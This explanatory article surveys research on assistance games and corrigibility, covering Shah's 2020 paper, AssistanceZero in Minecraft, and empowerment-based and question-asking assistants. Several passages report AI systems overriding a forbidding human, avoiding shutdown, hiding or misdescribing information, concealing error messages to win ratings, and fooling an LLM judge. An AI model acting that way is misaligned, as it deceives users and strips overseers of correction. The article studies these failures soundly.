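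A household robot that asked permission to pick up each mug would be corrigible but nearly useless, so Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. When their robots disobey, they typically pause or look for more information, and rarely carry out the plan the human has just rejected. This is reassuring when the robot's model of the human is roughly right, but Carey's robot, whose model is wrong, does what the human told it not to do.

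### Shah's answers

Shah has said that the 2020 paper left out shutdown because he didn't see it as a difference between the two designs. Optimal agents of either kind would tend to avoid being switched off.

He doesn't regard this as a flaw in an assistant whose model of people is correct. A toddler in a rage may wish its parents dead, but parents who cared only about the toddler's good would not act on that wish. The analogy works if the assistant, like the parents, understands the situation better than the person giving the order. In Carey's example, the person is right, and the assistant cannot tell that it is wrong.

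Shah is also not worried that an assistant would eventually settle on one reward function. People fear a fixed reward because they expect designers to get it wrong, whereas an assistant would have every reason to get it right. Suppose a superintelligent assistant has a billion years in which to improve the universe. Spending a thousand of them to learn one bit about the reward would use a millionth of its time, which is worthwhile if the bit has more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the rest. The calculation shows how patient an optimal assistant would be, but it applies only to questions the assistant considers open, so Carey's robot would spend no time checking the sign.

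Shah concedes that the assistant's good behaviour depends on getting both the human model and the set of possible rewards exactly right, which nobody knows how to do. He therefore treats assistance as a description of what people want from AI rather than a way to build it. He also concedes that its safety margins may be narrow, since a slightly wrong human model could lead to a slightly wrong reward and then to catastrophe. He isn't sure this would happen, because people have left a great deal of evidence that they do not want to be murdered, and a realistic assistant would learn from what they say as well as from what they do. When another researcher objected that an assistant nobody can switch off has even narrower margins, Shah agreed.

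### People who change their minds

The safety researcher Alex Flint raised a more basic doubt about CHAI's research, questioning whether people have the kind of objectives that an assistance game assumes. A rainforest has no unified goal, since its plants and animals compete, yet a person can clearly help or harm it. Flint thinks that humans, looked at closely, are not unified agents either. An AI that can only help things with goals may therefore be built on the wrong idea of what helping a person means.

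Shah answered that "helping" a thing makes sense only if one sees it as trying to do something. On his view, helping a tree means making it better at taking in water and producing seeds. Flint replied that watering a tree and cleaning parasites off its bark seem straightforward whether or not the tree has goals. He added that designers can revise their model of an AI whenever they like, but the AI can revise its model of humans only if the designers have built it to do so.

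Shah agrees with part of this, since the formal game assumes a fixed reward function and people change. The assumption matters because the belief update gives old evidence the same weight as new. Suppose an assistant thinks someone picks her preferred kind of food nine times out of ten. It starts with even odds between sweet and healthy food, then sees her choose sweet food a hundred times and healthy food the next twenty. It will put the odds that she prefers sweet food at 9^80 to 1. A richer θ could represent her as liking sweet things in one decade and healthy things in the next, but Shah doubts that what the assistant learned this way would carry over to new situations. He thinks the criticism would be correct if anyone planned to literally run an optimal solution of the game, but he doesn't expect it to apply to intelligent AI systems by default.

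Assistance has an advantage over reward learning, at least in principle, when a person's preferences change. A modeller can let θ, which represents those preferences, vary over time, and the assistant will follow it, while a reward learner that has finished asking questions will keep acting on the old preferences. But if the assistant's own actions can influence θ, the modeller also has to decide whether the assistant should serve the old preferences or the new ones.

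### Problems that assistance adds

Reward learning learns first and acts later, so engineers can inspect the learned reward function before anything acts on it. Assistance gives up this safety advantage because an assistant acts while it is still learning, which leaves no natural point for inspection. Its designers can add one by training it on existing evidence first and examining its beliefs before they deploy it, but they cannot inspect in advance what it will learn later.

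An assistant also uses its human model to interpret everything a person does while the work is going on, so an error in the model can leave the person unable to correct it. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building example, a person places a block on the side or on top, and the robot completes the shape. Suppose the robot assumes that she builds as she would alone, and gives the shape she wants a prior probability b. Her best move raises that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b), which is less than one half if b is below 1/3. The robot then completes the wrong shape wherever she places her block. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible because a person cannot steer it to every goal, whether or not she can switch it off.

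Their alternative, the robot that expects her to signal, lets her get either shape, whatever it believed at the start. They prove that one round of this reasoning is optimal in games where every goal has its own distinguishing move and making that move carries no penalty. They also argue that such a robot responds more to human cues even if its model of her is inaccurate. But responding more can lead to more mistakes. Suppose the first shape has a prior of 1/4 and she builds as she would alone. The robot that expects her to build this way always builds the second shape and is wrong 25% of the time. The robot that expects signals misreads her in half of the cases where she wants the second shape, so it is wrong 37.5% of the time. She can fix this by learning to signal, whereas no move gets her the first shape from the other robot.

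Even an assistant with a correct model may keep things from the person it is helping. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study games in which neither player sees everything, and find three reasons for an optimal assistant to hide information:

- The assistant knows something she does not. If it knows which versions of a program will work on her computer and cannot tell her, it does best to remove the others from the list she sees.
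- It wants to learn her preferences. It may misdescribe two options so that her choice between them reveals something useful for later.
- She makes mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is better, by either 1 or 7, and a long manual says by how much, while a summary says only which is better. If she is noisily rational (with β = 1), she earns about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

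The first two reasons disappear if the human and the assistant can communicate freely, though Emmons and colleagues point out that real communication takes effort and can fail. If the human knows the assistant's policy, she can also allow for what it hides, so her beliefs remain accurate on average. Reward learning has a similar problem, and Emmons and colleagues cite work showing that RLHF can teach a model to hide error messages to get better ratings. In their own similar example, an optimal assistant turns error logging back on because the human needs the messages to decide whether to run an experiment. An optimal assistant therefore hides things only when this helps her, but if its model of her is wrong, it may hide things when this doesn't help her.

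Private information also breaks the original off-switch result, even with a rational human. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a robot has code for deleting files that works on either the old or the new version of an operating system. The robot knows which kind of code it has, and the human knows which system she runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and these are the payoffs if the code runs:

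| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits for her decision, she should allow the code only on the new system, which gives an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the robot runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. If the robot could first tell her which kind of code it has, she would run only code that works, the average would rise to 2, and it would again be optimal for the robot to always wait. But Garber and colleagues show that letting the two exchange only some of what they know can make an optimal robot defer less than it would if they couldn't communicate at all.

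## Solving assistance problems, and what researchers did with the framing

The optimal assistants in the 2020 paper are hard to build because, as Shah explained on TalkRL, they have to keep a probability for every reward function the human might have. This is easy with three pie fillings, but 30 independent yes-or-no preferences give about a billion possible reward functions, and each further preference doubles the number. Laidlaw and colleagues report that earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals.

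### Training does not fix how a system reasons

Shah left assistance algorithms alone mainly because he expects the most capable AI to come from scaled-up deep learning, not because of the computation they require. If such AI came from explicit planning or search instead, designers could write the belief over θ into the program, and he would be keen to develop the approach. In deep learning, training searches through possible programs for one that scores well, and that program then does the reasoning. Designers control only how it behaves on the training inputs. Many programs behave identically on those inputs, but only some of them represent uncertainty about what the human wants.

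Suppose developers train a baking robot in kitchens where the owner always comes home before the filling goes in. One program asks her about the filling because it is unsure what she wants, another asks whenever a crust is finished, and both get perfect scores. If the owner instead leaves a note that says "cherry", the first program fills the pie and the second waits to ask her. The developers can add notes to the training, but programs that score perfectly may still differ in some other situation. Shah observed that anyone trying to solve this problem faces many of the questions that other alignment researchers already work on.

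He has therefore called assistance games "math poetry about what we want" and compared them to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Shah finds assistance games most useful for thinking about how a system should behave once it is deployed and has a person to learn from. He is less sure what they imply for training, when there is usually no human in the loop.

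In the 2022 interview, Shah said he did not plan further technical research on the paper's mathematical formulation. Others could look for algorithms that optimise it directly, but he thought this would achieve less than his other work. He still agreed with the paper's main point and expected to keep pushing for it, including in projects at DeepMind, his employer.

### Building houses in Minecraft

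Laidlaw and colleagues looked for such an algorithm. In their version of Minecraft, a person and an assistant build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. Only the person sees the blueprint, which is one of more than 10^400 possible blueprints. Both can move, place blocks and break them, and both gain a point for each correct change and lose one for each wrong change. The assistant can help with some tasks, for example digging out a foundation, while knowing little about the blueprint, but it needs to know a lot to help with the final decorations.

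They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes a policy more likely to repeat actions that earned reward. PPO easily learned to build a house from a visible blueprint, but it learned to do almost nothing when the blueprint was hidden. The shared reward depends partly on the human's actions, which the assistant barely controls, and even good guesses often lose points. Placing a block that has a 60% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, but loses a point 40% of the time. An untrained assistant is usually wrong, so early in training it mostly learns that building loses points.

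Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself helped slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the human from building so that it can place the blocks instead.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess by searching ahead through possible moves. A search needs to know what happens after each move and how much reward it earns. In an assistance game both depend on θ, which the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network that takes the history of play and produces four outputs:

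- the probability of each block type at each location, which is its estimate of θ
- a prediction of the human's next action
- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of the reward still to come

The search uses the first two outputs to simulate the human's responses and score each move. It uses the other two to choose which moves to explore and estimate how well they will turn out. After a batch of games, the network learns to imitate the search's choices and to predict the rewards that followed. It also learns to predict the human's actions and the blueprint, which the developers know because they ran the simulation.

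The first output makes the huge number of blueprints manageable, because with ten block types and 1,100 locations the network needs only 11,000 probabilities. These probabilities cannot represent that a wall is either all stone or all wood, but the network can revise its estimate for the whole wall as soon as the human places one stone block.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on 1,000 games with houses not in the training set. The human in these games was a network trained to imitate recorded players.

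| Who builds | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated human alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| With the best PPO assistant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

They then ran a study with real people. Each participant built the same house five times. The first build was for practice, and the other four were done in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with the expert. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero broke others that were wrong for the same reason.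 This is the third behaviour in Shah's argument, learning from a person while helping her. AssistanceZero could not ask questions in words, so the study offers little evidence about the other two behaviours.

The imitator's low score is weaker evidence against imitation than it looks, because the imitator learned from recordings of the expert in only nine games. But AssistanceZero's model of the human came from the same small set of recordings, 18 games in all. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, which would have required raters to judge single actions, more than half of which are just movements.

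### Separate predictions in one plan

AssistanceZero succeeded by separating prediction from action, which sounds like the design the 2020 paper argues against. PPO, which learned both together, failed.

AssistanceZero has separate modules, but it still counts as assistance in the paper's sense because its plan takes future learning into account. Its estimate of future reward depends on the whole history of play and comes from games in which the assistant kept learning, so a move that leads the human to reveal something useful can score higher than one that doesn't.

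It is unclear how much the assistant gains from anticipating what it will learn. None of the main comparisons includes an assistant that makes the same predictions but treats each one as final. In Fern's kitchen, such an assistant did almost as well as one that looked ahead.

Another result bears on Shah's doubts about deep learning. When Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly, the pair completed 80.2% of the house, about the same as before, so the search was needed only for training. The finished network behaves like an assistant, but nobody wrote the reasoning behind its choices. Its developers can read its predictions of the blueprint, but its actions aren't guaranteed to follow from them.

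### Finding a realistic model of the human

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight models of how people build. Two came from reinforcement learning, including one that approximates the "noisily rational" human of many assistance papers. Both predicted real players badly and built too fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. Models that only imitated the recordings were much better at predicting single actions, but their small errors accumulated. The best finished 71% in twenty minutes, while people finished 95%. Adding search to imitation produced a model that built at close to human speed, finishing 26% after three minutes and 91% after twenty. They used this model to train the assistant for the human study.

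Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023) show in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* how much a robot's model of its human partner can matter. Their robots cleared objects from a workspace with several kinds of simulated people. When those people were fully rational, the robot whose model matched the person did best. Adding a bonus for moves likely to bring information lowered one robot's reward in the first round, and after that it did about as well as it did without the bonus. This fits Shah's view that an assistant should seek information only when it will improve later actions.

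### What an algorithm can guarantee

AssistanceZero has no proof that its results are near the best possible. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove what efficient algorithms can and cannot guarantee in a simpler game that repeats for T rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The assistant also sees the reward, so it has more information than an assistant that only watches the human.

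The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. One policy gives the human an action for each preference, and the other gives the assistant a response to each of the human's actions. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5^15, or about 30 billion, possible pairs.

An algorithm can avoid checking them all because of diminishing returns. Once the assistant has a fixed response to each human action, she can pick the action that gets the best result for her current preference. A new combination of action and response adds less value when she already has good ones to choose from. Fast approximation methods exist for problems with this structure, and they reach a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best total. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues define the assistance regret as

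regret = (1 − 1/e) × (best total reward) − (actual total reward),

and give algorithms for both players that keep it to roughly T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two players agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of her actions into policies for the assistant, the regret falls to roughly T^(1/2), and halving the average shortfall takes only four times as many rounds.

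They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction above 63% in every such game unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out doing much better at something as regular as house-building. A more practical limitation of the positive result is that the human has to follow an algorithm too. She computes her policy from her past preferences and must change it rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. Her preferences may change between rounds, but not in response to what the assistant does.

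### Helping without inferring a goal

Some researchers avoid the belief over reward functions altogether. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes an assistant that tries to increase a person's influence over what happens next, which researchers call empowerment. It maximises

E[ Σ γ^t · I(a_H; s⁺ | s) ],

where s⁺ is a state some random number of steps in the future and I is mutual information, a measure of how much her current action reveals about that state. Suppose a person is equally likely to try either of two doors. If both are locked, her choice makes no difference and I is zero. If a robot unlocks them, her choice decides which room she enters and I is one bit. The robot has helped without knowing where she wants to go.

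The method outperformed earlier empowerment methods on synthetic tasks and worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. A theorem shows that enough empowerment over a long enough horizon guarantees a minimum average reward, provided that people's goals are spread evenly over all the possibilities, every state is reachable, and people are noisily rational.

That average is taken over all the goals a person might have, so the method doesn't use evidence about what this particular person wants. A robot that only empowered Alice might put all three pie fillings within her reach, but it would have no direct reason to add the cherries after she asked for them. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models to provide help that is obvious and general. It classifies empowerment methods as a special case of assistance games, with empowerment as a proxy for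 the person's reward.

### Training language models to ask

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how assistance games could replace RLHF for language models. Messages would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would simulate the user, and another would judge from the description whether the conversation had completed the task. The assistant would benefit from asking questions and gain little from fooling the user, because the judge sees the task description. But the judge is also a language model, so the assistant might learn to fool the judge instead.

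Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, built something similar for image generation, starting from older research on the value of information. They took a detailed description of an image, hid some details and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant questions a simulated user who knows the full description but volunteers nothing, then writes its own description for the image generator. Its reward is the share of hidden details it recovers, so recovering three of four equally weighted details scores 0.75.

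In a study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped participants match a reference image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time. By the 2020 paper's definitions, this is reward learning, because the assistant asks all its questions before the image is generated and the answers only convey information. The study is good evidence that training can teach a model to ask useful questions, but it doesn't test whether the model can postpone a question while it works.

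General training does not reliably teach models to ask clarifying questions. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, had three vision-language models work out what a speaker was referring to and told them to ask for clarification when unsure. Even in this simple task, the models often failed to recognise their uncertainty or to turn it into a suitable question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased. Their own system, REVOIR, is explicitly based on assistance games, but they cite CIRL and AssistanceZero for the reduction to a POMDP.

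### Who uses the 2020 paper

Shah said in 2020 that the paper explained the general benefits of assistance more clearly than CIRL had. He regarded CIRL's specific algorithm and its results about teaching as examples of what the formalism could do.

AssistanceZero builds on the paper's POMDP reduction, but researchers have also cited the paper for other reasons. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues credit it with showing that an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better than a reward learner can. Zhao and colleagues use the term "assistance paradigm" for collaborations where only the human sets the goals. They contrast these with their own task, in which the robot has constraints too.

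De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, come closest to testing the paper's comparison. They cite it for the point that an assistant that learns while it helps can reduce the uncertainty that matters for its decisions. Their assistant suggests actions to a decision-maker, who can reject them, and it learns both her goals and her biases from how she responds. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing an inventory, it earned her significantly more reward than systems that first learned her reward function and then took over. This supports the 2020 argument, but some of the advantage may come from her ability to reject bad advice.

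The paper's influence on AI companies is harder to establish. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Its extended abstract doesn't mention assistance games, although the bibliography includes CIRL. The plan favours methods that developers can quickly add to current training. The behaviours it suggests training for include checking with the user before important, irreversible actions and pausing after unexpectedly negative feedback. An assistant would often do both, but developers could want these behaviours for other reasons, so the similarity is not evidence that the 2020 paper influenced the plan.
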